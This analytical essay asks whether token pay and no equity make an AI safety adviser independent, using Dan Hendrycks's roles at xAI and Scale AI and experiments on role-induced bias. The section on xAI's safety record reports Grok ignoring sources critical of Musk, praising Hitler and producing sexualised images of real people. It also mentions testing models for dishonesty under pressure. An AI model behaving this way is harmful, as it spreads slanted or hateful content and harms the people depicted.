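# Does Forgoing Pay and Equity Make an In-House AI Safety Adviser Independent?

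## What an in-house safety adviser is and what "independent" means

An in-house AI safety adviser is a person or panel that a company chooses to advise it on the safety or ethics of its AI systems and trusts with confidential information. Only some are on the payroll. People who depend on a company for income may tell it what it wants to hear. Some advisers respond to this worry by accepting only token pay, a salary too small to matter to them, and no equity, meaning shares, options or other rights that gain value as the company does.

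Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and became safety adviser to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in 2023. According to his short contributor biography for the Singapore Conference on AI (SCAI, 2025), he holds the role "independently with a symbolic $1 salary and no equity". Goldman (2024) reported in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI* that Hendrycks has described his advisory posts in similar terms. Most readers will infer that he is independent because he forgoes pay and equity, though the biography doesn't state this. Whether that inference is justified depends on what such an adviser is for and on which of several things "independent" means.

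### What advisers do, and the roles around them

Most of the writing on the subject is about panels. *How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) defines an ethics board as "a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behavior" and lists six jobs a company might give it. The board could advise the company's directors, for instance on research priorities or a military partnership. It could oversee the release of models and the publication of research. It could help with risk assessments, by trying to get round a safety filter itself or by commissioning an outside audit. It could review how the company handles risk more generally. It could interpret the company's published ethics principles in particular cases. And it could take whistleblowing reports from worried engineers. A single adviser could do several of these jobs, but could hardly do all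 of them in a few hours a month.

Some panels consist of employees, who can easily learn what is going on, but the company fully controls the panel's structure and membership. Others are separate legal bodies under contract. They are freer of the company's internal incentives but know less, because they rely on public information and what the company decides to share. Nearly all panels can only make recommendations. In 2023 Schuett and colleagues knew of one board with binding powers, Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn the company's decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. Pay ranges from nothing to a reported six-figure salary at Meta's board. Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service is reasonable only where the work is part-time or light, because few qualified people could otherwise afford to do it, which suggests that token pay suits an adviser who earns a living elsewhere.

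An advisory body does not necessarily act as a check on the company it advises. Anthropic (2025), the company that makes the Claude models, announced a National Security and Public Sector Advisory Council of eleven former senators and senior officials to identify valuable uses of AI in government and deepen the company's public partnerships. Hardly anyone would ask whether people advising a company on new opportunities like these were independent.

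Safety employees do much of the same work as a safety adviser, but on ordinary employment terms. xAI advertised a *Senior Analyst* job in child-safety enforcement at $43.75 to $62.50 an hour plus equity, and a *Member of Technical Staff, Safety (Alignment)* job at $180,000 to $440,000 a year. An adviser paid a dollar earns far less than these employees and may be making a real sacrifice.

Directors have power that an adviser lacks, since even a very able and well-informed adviser may have no vote. A company's board can replace its senior executives, and some boards have particular authority over safety. When the researcher Paul Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, he took a seat on its Safety and Security Committee (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). That committee has the final decision on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to a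 Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*). At Anthropic, the board is itself controlled by a trust, and an astrophysicist joined that trust in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

Outside evaluators test a company's systems or its safety claims without belonging to it. There should soon be more of them, because AI companies have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026) describes a California proposal to require frontier AI companies to have independent third parties embedded in them, who would verify their safety frameworks and assess their evaluations. Such a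 verifier would work inside the company, much like an in-house adviser, but would be there because the state required it. A hired auditor works outside the company but is paid by it. Being inside a company and being paid by it are therefore separate matters, and neither determines whether someone is independent.

Internal auditors, who also scrutinise an organisation from within, distinguish advisory services from assurance services. The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines advisory services as advice given "without providing assurance", on terms agreed with those who receive it. Assurance services are objective assessments, and assurance is a statement meant to raise other people's confidence. An adviser who privately tells a company which tests to run is doing advisory work. Once anyone publicly describes the adviser as independent, the adviser's name also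 serves partly as assurance, for people who never hear the advice. In *Setting the Record Straight*, a study of company directors, Clarke (2006) asked why directors must be independent if the company wants them for their advice. For a safety adviser, the most likely reason is that outsiders rely on them too.

### Independent of whom, about what, and for whom

A person is independent only in relation to someone or something else, so a claim of independence is hard to test unless we know who or what the person is supposed to be independent of.

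Clarke, a law professor, shows that whether owning shares compromises a director's independence depends on what the director is meant to be independent of. In American corporate law, independent directors are usually there to protect shareholders from managers, so they must be free of management. Owning shares then seems to be an advantage, because it gives directors the shareholders' own reasons to be watchful. On another view, a director's judgment should be free of any financial interest in the company, so owning shares counts against independence. Regulators have taken both approaches. The New York Stock Exchange does not treat even a large holding as disqualifying in itself, while Chinese rules excluded anyone with one per cent of the shares.

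A safety adviser's independence is presumably for the benefit of the people an unsafe system would hurt, most of whom have never heard of the adviser. If so, the adviser needs to be independent of the founder and the shareholders as well as management, and of anybody who funds the adviser's other work and has a stake in the company's fortunes. Clarke similarly concludes that a director charged with the public interest should arguably be independent of everyone with an interest in the company and follow conscience alone. He adds that it is hard to see how anyone could hold such a director to account.

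Independence also depends on what the advice is about. In the lecture *A Declaration of Independence*, Seitz (2023), the chief justice of Delaware, describes the inquiry into a director's independence as "highly contextual". Delaware judges, who decide many of the leading American cases on company boards, ask whether a director decided a particular question on its merits or under some extraneous influence, and they treat the stock exchanges' general tests as only a start. A safety adviser who designed a company's test for dangerous biological knowledge might be able to judge its privacy policy impartially but not the test. Seitz also compares other professions. A judge is independent in being free of any control except the law's, and a lawyer owes loyalty to the client even when somebody else pays the fee, but neither is expected to work for token pay.

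Independence is the absence of certain ties. *The Fetishization of Independence*, a law article on company directors, calls it "an essentially negative quality" that current rules have turned into an end in itself. Clarke similarly complains that the New York rules try to remove the wish to please management without ensuring that any other motive is present. Token pay likewise removes a reason to flatter the company but doesn't give the adviser a reason to read the files.

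### Four things the word can cover

*Independence of judgment* means forming a view without being swayed by what the company or its head would like to hear. *Independence of position* means being able to state an unwelcome view without losing the role or anything else the adviser values. It is high when the adviser expects to lose little by speaking. *Appearance of independence* is how independent an informed outsider would think the adviser is, given the adviser's known ties. *Influence* is the power to change what the company does. It is not a kind of independence, but people who hear that a company has an independent safety adviser tend to assume the adviser has influence too.

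An invented company with four advisers shows how far these can come apart.

- Adams has concluded, on the evidence, that the next model is unsafe. She lives on her consulting fee, her brother is the chief executive, and she would lose the contract if she wrote her conclusion down. Nobody has ever acted on her memos. She has independence of judgment and nothing else.
- Brandt has a post for life, on a salary that nobody can cut, and he wants nothing more from anyone. But he was the founder's spokesman for thirty years, as everybody knows, and he still believes whatever the founder believes. His reports go into a drawer. His position is independent.
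- Cole takes a dollar a year, owns no shares and has no known connection with anyone at the company. She hopes, and has told nobody, that the founder will pay for an institute she wants to run, and she trims each report to suit. Her reports go into the same drawer. She has the appearance.
- Dunne is the founder's business partner and holds a fortune in shares. Launches wait when he asks them to. His opinion of a model's safety follows the share price, the whole trade knows it, and the founder would drop him the day he said something truly unwelcome. He has influence.

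A reporter who asked only about pay and shares would pick Cole.

Auditors have long had terms for part of this problem. ACCA's *The Chartered Certified Accountants’ Code of Ethics and Conduct* (2026), which reproduces the international code of ethics for accountants, distinguishes independence of mind, which auditors have also called independence in fact, from independence in appearance. An auditor has independence of mind when no compromising influence affects the conclusion. An auditor lacks independence in appearance when "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude from the circumstances that the auditor's integrity or objectivity had suffered. This hypothetical third party weighs all the relevant facts that the accountant knows or ought to know. A salary figure in a biography would be one of those facts, but it would not be enough to satisfy such a person.

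The code also sorts the threats to independence into five categories. Self-interest is the one that token pay is meant to deal with, and even self-interest covers "a financial or other interest". The remaining four need no money at all:

| Threat | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Self-review | The adviser judges work that he or a colleague did |
| Advocacy | The adviser promotes the company's position until objectivity suffers |
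| Familiarity | A long or close relationship makes the adviser too sympathetic |
| Intimidation | Pressure, actual or perceived, deters the adviser from acting objectively |

Threats can also combine, and the accountant must consider their joint effect. If a threat is too great, the accountant can remove its cause, apply a safeguard that reduces it to an acceptable level, or turn down the work. Giving up pay and shares is a way of removing a cause. The code also bears on the dollar salary, because it gives volunteer accountants inside an organisation the same ethical responsibilities as employees. An unpaid accountant must therefore still consider every threat on the list.

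Internal auditors use different terms. They define independence as a set of conditions, such as direct access to the board and freedom from interference, and objectivity as an unbiased attitude. These roughly correspond to independence of position and independence of judgment. *Independence and Objectivity*, guidance from the British and Irish professional body, the Chartered IIA, treats each as unreliable alone, because well-placed auditors may still be biased and unbiased auditors in a weak position may give way to management. The guidance has no data behind it, but its reasoning applies easily to an in-house safety adviser.

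### The argument from the dollar salary

Written out in full, the inference from the dollar to the independence needs four premises.

1. Pay and equity give an adviser an interest in the company's success.
2. That interest bends advice.
3. Refusing both removes the interest.
4. No other tie or lever of comparable strength remains.

So the adviser is independent.

Premise 1 is easy to grant for equity, which by definition is worth more when the company is. It holds less well for pay, because a fixed salary does not rise with the company's value. A salary mainly gives the adviser an interest in keeping the job, and so in not annoying whoever can end it. Premise 2 is a claim about how people behave, and we need evidence to know whether the effect is large, trifling, or limited to some kinds of judgment. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition if "the interest" means the one that the money created.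 If it means any interest in the company's doing well, an adviser who refuses the money may still have much of that interest, and premise 3 then depends on premise 4.

The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which rules out every influence other than pay. Without that premise, the argument leaves open that an adviser who takes no money is biased by something else. The adviser's terms of pay cannot establish premise 4. Someone would have to examine each of the other possible influences, such as the adviser's friendships and hopes, who made the appointment and who can end it.

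Premises 2 and 4 are also in tension. If owning shares can bias the advice of a careful and well-meaning person, then admiration for a founder or fear of losing access to the most interesting work in the field might bias it too. Someone who thinks experts are hard to bias can easily accept premise 4, but has less reason to care about the salary.

A defender of token pay could instead treat the refusal as evidence of character. People who turn down shares that may one day be worth a fortune have shown that money is not their main motive. That is useful to know about an adviser, and this argument does not rely on premise 3. It still needs something like premise 4, though, because someone who cares little about money may care a great deal about the same mission as the founder.

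## The one-dollar adviser: Dan Hendrycks at xAI and Scale AI

In the spring of 2023, when the press reported that Musk would found a new AI organisation, the newsletter that Hendrycks edits at the Center for AI Safety warned that the move would probably increase competition between developers and leave less time for making AI systems safe. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior member of the new company, xAI, to ask how it planned to approach safety. According to a profile in Time, that email led to his recruitment. Hendrycks credited his doctoral research on safety for the offer, and said that he met Musk only late in the interviews. Peters and Roth (2023), in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI*, reported the appointment for The Verge that July.

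Hendrycks told Time that he took a dollar a year and held no equity in order to avoid conflicts of interest. He could afford this because he kept his main job at the Center for AI Safety. The center then had more than a dozen employees and got over 90 per cent of its money through Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose main backer had also invested in xAI's competitor Anthropic, as VentureBeat reported. xAI therefore could not have threatened his livelihood by ending the arrangement.

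The story of the email also bears on whether Hendrycks had other ties to xAI, because it shows that Musk did not give the post to an old friend. But the two men agreed about a good deal. According to VentureBeat, Musk had helped persuade AI leaders to sign the statement on extinction risk that Hendrycks's centre published in May 2023. By November 2024, Goldman was describing Hendrycks as close to Musk. An adviser who starts as a stranger to the founder may later become close to him, and a one-dollar salary would not reveal that.

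After his appointment, Hendrycks stood by the warning in his newsletter. He told Time that competitive pressures were the largest risk factor and that he had raised them when he first met Musk. By his account, Musk agreed that "the extinction race" was not one to try to win. Repeating to a magazine a criticism of his new client's whole venture showed some independence of judgment, though he probably risked little by it, since Musk had agreed with him and the criticism applied to every other AI company too. He joined anyway because he thought Musk's resources would make xAI a leading company and he would rather advise it on safety than not, which is a sensible reason if the advice changes something.

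### The stake in Gray Swan

The one clear dispute about Hendrycks's financial interests concerned his investment in another company, Gray Swan AI, which makes tools for auditing the risks of AI models. In 2024 he played a large part in drafting SB 1047, a California bill to set safety standards for developers of advanced AI. Critics pointed out that the bill would require the companies it covered to use auditing tools, so he stood to gain from a law he was helping to write. Hendrycks replied on X that he would divest and stay on at Gray Swan as an unpaid adviser. Goldman reported this promise, but not a completed sale. California's governor vetoed the bill that September.

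All this happened while Hendrycks was advising xAI on his usual terms. He had no equity in xAI, but a reader could easily have taken "no equity" to describe his finances in general. A disclosure that covers only the company being advised leaves out any stake in other companies whose fortunes depend on the same advice or laws.

The stake also shows that money can bias an adviser in more than one direction. Shares in xAI would have given Hendrycks a reason to go easy on the company, whereas his stake in a firm that sells safety audits gave him, if anything, a reason to favour more auditing of xAI and everyone else. People who worry about AI risk may prefer the second bias, but it is still a bias, and a critic who thought the bill excessive had good grounds for asking about the stake.

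Divesting was the right remedy for that particular problem, if Hendrycks went through with it, because it removes the profit. But someone who has backed a company and continues to advise it can still want it to do well, so anyone who already suspected Hendrycks of favouring Gray Swan would have had less reason to do so afterwards, but still some.

### Twelve dollars from Scale AI

In November 2024 Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI, which labels the data that other companies use to train their models. He joked that the role paid "12x my xAI role", meaning twelve dollars a year, and added that he held no equity there or in his other advisory roles. He and Scale had already worked together for a year on research and on evaluating models' safety and capabilities.

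As the joke implies, multiplying token pay by twelve makes no real difference. Even a very small equity holding would have given Hendrycks a stronger financial interest in Scale than token pay did. Goldman put the company's value at $14 billion when he joined. It later grew to nearly $29 billion, according to Meta's *Alexandr Wang*, a page about Scale's founder, who moved to Meta in June 2025 as its first chief AI officer. One ten-thousandth of Scale's shares would have been worth about $1.4 million when Hendrycks joined and, ignoring dilution, about $2.9 million at the later valuation. It is not known whether Scale offered him equity, and he made a sacrifice only if he turned down equity he could have had.

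Scale may have got more than advice for its twelve dollars. Goldman observed that the appointment brought the company someone with connections throughout the industry, and that it might strengthen Scale's links with the incoming Trump administration, because Musk had backed Trump and was about to take a government role. This was a reporter's interpretation, and Hendrycks may not have had any of this in mind. If it is right, part of his value to Scale lay in his standing with Musk, which would have given him a reason to stay on good terms with Musk that did not appear in either company's accounts.

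Some profiles also list Meta among the companies Hendrycks advised. This is plausible given Wang's move there, but the dates and terms of the role are unclear, and his arrangement at Meta may not have been the same as at Scale.

### What the role involved

We know exactly what Hendrycks was paid but very little about his work. Time described him as advising on how to make xAI's systems as safe as they can be. Goldman wrote that he had started "advising Musk about AI safety" when Musk founded the company. SCAI gave his title and said that he held the role independently. These descriptions are compatible, but they leave open whether he mainly advised the engineers or Musk. If he mainly advised Musk, then Musk controlled the company and could presumably stop asking for his advice at any time.

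These accounts don't give the hours he worked or the documents and unreleased models he could examine. They also don't specify who had to answer his recommendations, whether he could delay a release, or who could dismiss him and on what grounds. xAI may have settled some of these matters in a contract or published them elsewhere, but someone who reads about Hendrycks in a newspaper or conference programme learns only about his financial arrangements.

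Two hypothetical contracts show how much this leaves out. Under the first, the adviser sees every safety test before a launch, sends his conclusions to the whole board, and keeps his post for three years unless the board votes to remove him. Under the second, the founder decides when to consult the adviser. Both advisers receive a dollar and no shares, and SCAI's description of the role would fit either of them. But the first could keep raising objections, while the founder might stop consulting the second after one unwelcome opinion.

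An adviser without formal rights also depends on colleagues being willing to tell him things, and xAI lost many of its senior people. Babuschkin, who had been Hendrycks's first contact, left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm. Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reports that six of the twelve founders had gone by February 2026. Hendrycks may have had other good contacts by then. But after such departures, an employee on the safety team would still have had access to the office and internal systems, whereas an outside adviser might have had to find new contacts.

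### xAI's safety record

xAI's chatbot, Grok, went wrong in public several times during these years. In February 2025 users found that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin blamed an employee who had made the change without approval, and xAI reversed it. In May Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to posts on other subjects, and xAI again blamed an unauthorised change. In July it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", for which the company apologised. In January 2026 people used Grok to make sexualised pictures of real women, and some of minors, out of ordinary photographs. British and European regulators opened investigations, and xAI restricted the feature.

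It would be unfair to blame Hendrycks for any of this without knowing what he was asked and what he answered. A part-time adviser can hardly stop an employee from editing a chatbot's instructions in the middle of the night. He could have told the company that no single employee should be able to do so, and perhaps he did. The second unauthorised change came only three months after the first, which suggests that nobody had fixed the problem, but we can't tell from this whether Hendrycks missed it or the company ignored him.

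His influence is a little easier to look for in xAI's risk management framework, which set out how the company would test its models and when it would release them. xAI published a draft in February 2025 and a revised version in August, about three months later than promised. The framework is mostly about the risk that people will use a model to help make weapons or mount cyberattacks, and the risk that humans will lose control of it. Hendrycks had been writing about both for years. xAI's chosen tests include WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that would help someone build weapons or attack computer systems, and MASK, which checks whether a model under pressure will contradict the beliefs it otherwise expresses. Hendrycks and his centre helped create both tests with Scale AI and others.

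This is suggestive, but other developers and researchers also use these tests, and xAI might have chosen them without prompting. How strictly a company applies a test matters too. xAI said it would release a model only if its dishonesty rate on MASK was below 50%, a lenient threshold for a company whose founder says that the safest AI would be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". Whoever proposed that threshold, an adviser who had helped build the test would have been poorly placed to judge impartially how well the framework worked. Accountants would call this a self-review threat, which does not depend on how much the adviser is paid.

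The framework also has little to do with the incidents, because its tests measure other things. A company could follow it fully and still release a chatbot that insults Jews or digitally undresses strangers. So even if Hendrycks shaped the whole document, Grok's worst public failures would be poor evidence about the quality of his work, though they might be evidence that he and xAI defined safety too narrowly. An adviser's priorities can affect what he warns about as much as his loyalties do, and Hendrycks held his priorities long before xAI existed.

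Hendrycks publicly defended xAI at least once. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4 without the safety report that its competitors usually publish with a new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the omission. Hendrycks wrote on X that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. He may well have been right, and if the criticism was false, he had good reason to correct it. But xAI had not published the results, and it released a short report only in August, so for a few weeks the public had his word instead of the data. He was now assuring outsiders about xAI as well as advising it privately, and how far they could trust that assurance depended on how independent he was and how much he had seen.

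Good outcomes are equally hard to attribute to Hendrycks. In August 2024 Musk publicly supported SB 1047, although the bill would have applied to xAI. Hendrycks had helped draft the bill and may have influenced him, but Musk had been calling for AI regulation for years before they met and might have supported it anyway.

### The end of the advisory roles

On 18 November 2026 Hendrycks spoke on a panel at the New York Times's DealBook Summit. The moderator, Michael Barbaro, told the audience that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Hendrycks then called for an indefinite pause on the largest training runs. He would exempt narrow systems, such as voice models and DeepMind's protein-structure model AlphaFold, and would let companies keep selling access to their existing models while making them more secure.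 He said he used to favour narrow technical rules, but that the companies had blocked these for years, and "we're going to need a more blunt intervention".

On the same day, his centre publicly attacked Anthropic, whose shares were about to begin trading. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of racing to build AI that improves itself while using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public. The press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026), said the centre was joining a coalition of signatories. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #86* that the centre had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatures. Constantin (2026) noted in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that Babuschkin was among the signatories.

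Anthropic competes with xAI. Collecting signatures from Nobel laureates and Fields medallists takes time, so the centre must have been preparing the statement while its director was still advising Anthropic's competitors. An outsider who knew this could reasonably wonder whether he was applying the same standard to all these companies. But the pause he called for would stop xAI's largest training runs too. The statement's introduction also accuses Anthropic "and its rivals" of the same race, and explains that it singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as a safety company. Two months earlier, in *Suicidal Compassion*, an article critical of the whole industry, Hendrycks (2026) had already argued that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction for the sake of a universe full of happy AIs.

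Forgoing equity helped Hendrycks most here. If he had owned shares in xAI, his critics could have dismissed the statement as an attempt to damage a competitor just before the largest share sale in history, and his supporters would have had no good answer. Because he owned none, his critics had to argue with what the statement said or look for a motive other than profit.

His reasons for giving up the advisory roles are less clear. He may have left so that he could speak freely. If so, the roles had limited his freedom to speak even at a dollar a year, and he had been less independent than his pay suggested. Or he may have decided that his advice was no longer achieving much, which would fit his remark about companies blocking regulation and would be evidence of his limited influence more than of his independence. He may also have wanted to avoid attacking one AI company while advising others.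 The companies may even have ended the arrangements themselves. Barbaro's remark is consistent with all four explanations.

Whatever the reason, leaving cost Hendrycks little money. An employee with unvested shares might have had to give up a fortune or wait another year, but Hendrycks had no shares, and he had kept his job running an institute. Other experts could not easily do the same, because few of them run an institute that pays them to work on AI safety.

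If xAI was among the companies Barbaro had in mind, the arrangement there lasted more than three years and cost the company three or four dollars. So a well-known researcher can turn down money from the companies he advises and still be wanted by them, and nobody can plausibly accuse Hendrycks of having kept quiet to protect his shares in xAI. But his case can't show whether he would have advised xAI differently on $400,000 a year, because he never advised it on those terms. People who refuse a salary may also be people whom a salary would not have swayed. Separating the effect of the money from the character of the person who refuses it would require comparing many people giving opinions on the same questions, some of them paid by an interested party and some not.

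## Whether taking no pay changes what an adviser says

Pay can change what an adviser says in two ways. An adviser who sees evidence suggesting that a new model is unsafe may keep quiet because she needs her fee and expects to lose it if she speaks. She knows that she lacks independence of position. Another adviser may not see the danger at all, because working for the company has made him read the same evidence more favorably than an outsider would. This is a lack of independence of judgment, and he would sincerely deny it. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, call this second problem moral seduction and use the idea to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

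Token pay reduces deliberate silence, because an adviser who takes it has almost no pay to lose by speaking up. Whether it also reduces unconscious bias depends on whether that bias comes from the money or from working for someone. Several experiments offer evidence on this question.

### Bias towards the side one works for

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) begins with a study of 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms. Each auditor read five invented cases in which the accounting rules gave no clear answer, and decided whether to approve the company's accounts. Half read that the company had hired them as its auditor, and half that they were working for an outside investor. Those working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those working for the investor.

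The gap is modest, and the two groups did not differ significantly when the auditors gave their own figures for the same items. But the client was imaginary, and the auditors had good reason to be careful, because they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias" and had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that closed after its conviction for obstructing justice.

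Both groups imagined that somebody had engaged them, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of pay. Moore and colleagues varied the pay in their next experiment. They put 112 people into groups of four: a buyer, a seller, and an agent for each. Everyone read the same information about a company for sale. The agents advised their clients on its value, and then each gave the experimenters an estimate that the clients never saw. Eight professors of accounting and finance had valued the company at $14 million, and agents earned an extra $3 if this second estimate came within $3 million of that. Some agents received a fixed $9. Others received $3 plus 50 cents for every million dollars the final price moved in their client's favour. The rest received $3 plus whatever the client chose to give them afterwards, up to $10.

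In private, the sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. They gained nothing by leaning towards their clients at this stage, and many lost the $3. The form of pay made no significant difference to the private estimates, and the agents on a fixed fee leaned towards their clients too. The agents knew their role had affected them, but not by how much. Buyers' agents thought it had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but their estimates were $4.2 million below the professors'.

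Money may still affect belief. The experiment had only 56 agents, spread over six combinations of role and pay, so it could have detected only a large difference. The sums were also tiny. To an agent paid by results, the whole $7.8 million gap between the two sides was worth $3.90, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of shares worth millions. And every agent got something, so none was in the position of an adviser on a dollar a year. But the agents on fixed fees show that people can become biased towards a client even when their pay doesn't depend on what they conclude.

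A third experiment gave every agent the fixed $9 and varied how well they knew their clients. Some never met the client, some sat beside the client and exchanged only papers, and some chatted for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies. The sellers' agents again gave higher private estimates than the buyers' agents, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Chatting made no significant difference. Agents who never met their clients leaned towards them by an average of $1.4 million, compared with $3.5 million for the other agents, but the difference could have been due to chance.

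In *Role-Induced Bias in Court* (2012), Engel and Glöckner asked 149 students in Bonn to play an intern working for either the prosecution or the defence in a case of theft from a company safe. The students had no actual client and were given twenty minutes to outline a pleading. They then guessed how a real court had decided the case on the same evidence, and got €5 if they were right. Although they no longer had any reason to favour either side, 64 per cent of the prosecution's interns predicted a conviction, compared with 50 per cent of the defence's. Engel and Glöckner repeated the experiment with 92 people and a €100 prize, paid out in one case in ten. The gap was 16 points, but with fewer people the result was only marginally significant.

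The students had rated the same kinds of evidence before they knew their roles and did so again at the end. By then they gave less weight to evidence against their own side, while their opinion of the evidence in its favour had hardly changed. A safety adviser with this bias would find a worrying test result a little less worrying than he should, but would not invent reasons to trust the model.

The best-known experiments on this subject use a lawsuit over a collision between a motorcycle and a car. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, had pairs of people negotiate a settlement. Some learned which side they were on before they read the case papers and others only afterwards. Those who knew their side first were less likely to settle, apparently because each had come to see the papers as favouring them. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in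 *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. They counted this as a successful replication, but their own statistical analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect, so the result is less certain than its fame suggests.

*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) used the same lawsuit to look for a way to reduce the bias. Before bargaining for course grades, 98 business students each predicted what a judge had awarded on a $100,000 claim. Plaintiffs' predictions exceeded defendants' by about $21,800 on average. In other pairs, where the students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the gap was about $4,700, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Only 4 per cent of the pairs who made these lists failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent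 of the ordinary pairs. In earlier experiments, telling people about the bias had not worked, because they expected it to affect their opponents but not themselves. A reminder to be neutral also failed to help the law students in Spamann's *Extension* (2020), who had come to favour their assigned side within 40 minutes.

So being on a side can bias people even when they have little or no money at stake. It is less clear how strongly this applies to a safety adviser, who is supposed to find fault, because most of these people had just been acting as advocates. The auditors are a closer comparison, and the difference between them was eight percentage points. An adviser who also defends the company in public, as Hendrycks did when xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, becomes more like the advocates.

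Real advisers also choose whom they advise. Spamann points out that practising lawyers overrate their clients' chances too, but that this is hard to interpret because lawyers choose which side to work for. Similarly, an adviser may join a company because she already thinks it more responsible than its rivals. If so, her bias would predate the role, and forgoing a salary would not remove it.

There is better evidence that listing the reasons a case might be wrong reduces unconscious bias than that waiving fees does. A company could, at no cost, ask its adviser to write down the strongest reasons its safety case might be wrong before giving an overall opinion.

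### When an adviser decides to keep quiet

Deliberate silence is easier to analyse, because the adviser already has an unwelcome opinion and only has to decide whether to state it. The following model is an illustration, and nobody has measured the quantities in it. An adviser dissents when

V > p × (S + E + A + R)

Here V is the value the adviser puts on speaking, and p is the chance that speaking will end the role. The letters in brackets are what the adviser would then lose: S is pay, E is equity, A is access and influence, and R is standing and other support, such as grants or invitations that depend on the company's goodwill. We express them all in dollars so that they can be compared, even those that can't be bought. The right-hand side is then the expected loss from dissent.

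Suppose a salaried employee would lose $300,000 in pay before finding an equally good job, and $900,000 in shares. An adviser paid a dollar a year would lose the same access and standing, but no shares and almost no pay. The table also includes two other one-dollar advisers in less comfortable circumstances.

| Who | S | E | A | R | p | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried employee | $300,000 | $900,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $300,000 |
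| One-dollar adviser | $1 | $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $60,000 |
| One-dollar adviser whom the founder drops easily | $1 | $0 | $200,000 | $100,000 | 90% | $270,000 |
| One-dollar adviser whose institute needs the founder's money | $1 | $0 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | 20% | $440,000 |

If speaking is worth $100,000 to each of them, the ordinary one-dollar adviser speaks and the employee doesn't. If it is worth only $40,000, both keep quiet, and if it is worth $350,000, both speak. Setting S and E to zero therefore changes the decision only when V lies between the cost that remains, p × (A + R), and the full cost, which here means between $60,000 and $300,000. That range is wide, and an adviser with ordinary motives could easily fall within it.

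The other two advisers gain much less from refusing money. An adviser whom the founder would probably drop after one unwelcome memo has an expected loss from speaking up almost as high as the employee's. An adviser whose institute depends on the founder has a higher expected loss than the employee, and would keep quiet at $350,000, when the employee would speak. All three advisers could truthfully say they take a dollar and no equity.

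V depends partly on whether anyone will listen to the adviser, which changing her pay would not affect. Suppose she would value preventing a bad release at $1 million. If her objection has a one-in-ten chance of preventing it, speaking is worth $100,000 to her, apart from any satisfaction in having been honest. If the company usually ignores her and the chance is one in a hundred, speaking is worth only $10,000, and she may see little point in it.

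Caring about safety doesn't always make dissent more likely either, because it raises V but can also raise A. An adviser who thinks nobody else at the company takes the danger seriously will be very reluctant to lose her place there. She may save her objections for a more important occasion, and could keep postponing them indefinitely. This is a respectable reason for silence, and it can affect the most conscientious advisers most.

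The model includes a loss only when the role ends, but an adviser may keep the title after a quarrel and find that the founder no longer returns her calls. It also assumes she has reached an unwelcome conclusion. If unconscious bias has already led her to think the AI model is safe, she has no such conclusion to weigh against her pay, and setting S and E to zero has no effect.

### Refused pay and secured pay

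Another way to stop people from keeping quiet to protect their income is to give them an income that nobody can take away. In *Federalist No. 79* (1788), Alexander Hamilton defended the clause in the proposed American constitution that forbids Congress to cut a sitting judge's salary. He argued that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He wanted judges to have adequate pay that the legislature could not use against them, rather than no pay. Congress may still raise judges' salaries, since inflation could make a decent salary inadequate over a long career.

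So Hamilton thought the danger was that someone else had discretion over the pay. In the model, token pay makes S too small to affect the decision. Secured pay can make S large, but S still doesn't affect the decision, because an unwelcome opinion doesn't put it at risk. A company could secure an adviser's pay by giving three years' fees to a third party at the start, with instructions to pay them out whatever the adviser says.

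Hamilton's argument applies to unpaid advisers too, because whoever controls their main income has the power he described. xAI had no such power over Hendrycks, but his center relied on a foundation for most of its money. Refusing a company's pay leaves an adviser dependent on someone else, which is an improvement only if that funder has less reason to want a particular answer.

An adviser whose fee is secured for three years may still be tempted to please the company in the hope of another three. In the experiment by Moore and colleagues, only 17 per cent of the agents who hoped for a reward from their clients endorsed the client's valuation outright, compared with about half of the other agents. But two-thirds of the changes suggested by those hoping for a reward made the valuation more extreme in the client's favour. An adviser can therefore disagree with a company regularly and still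 be telling its managers what they want to hear. A single term with no possibility of renewal would remove that temptation, but the company would lose the adviser just as she had learned how it works.

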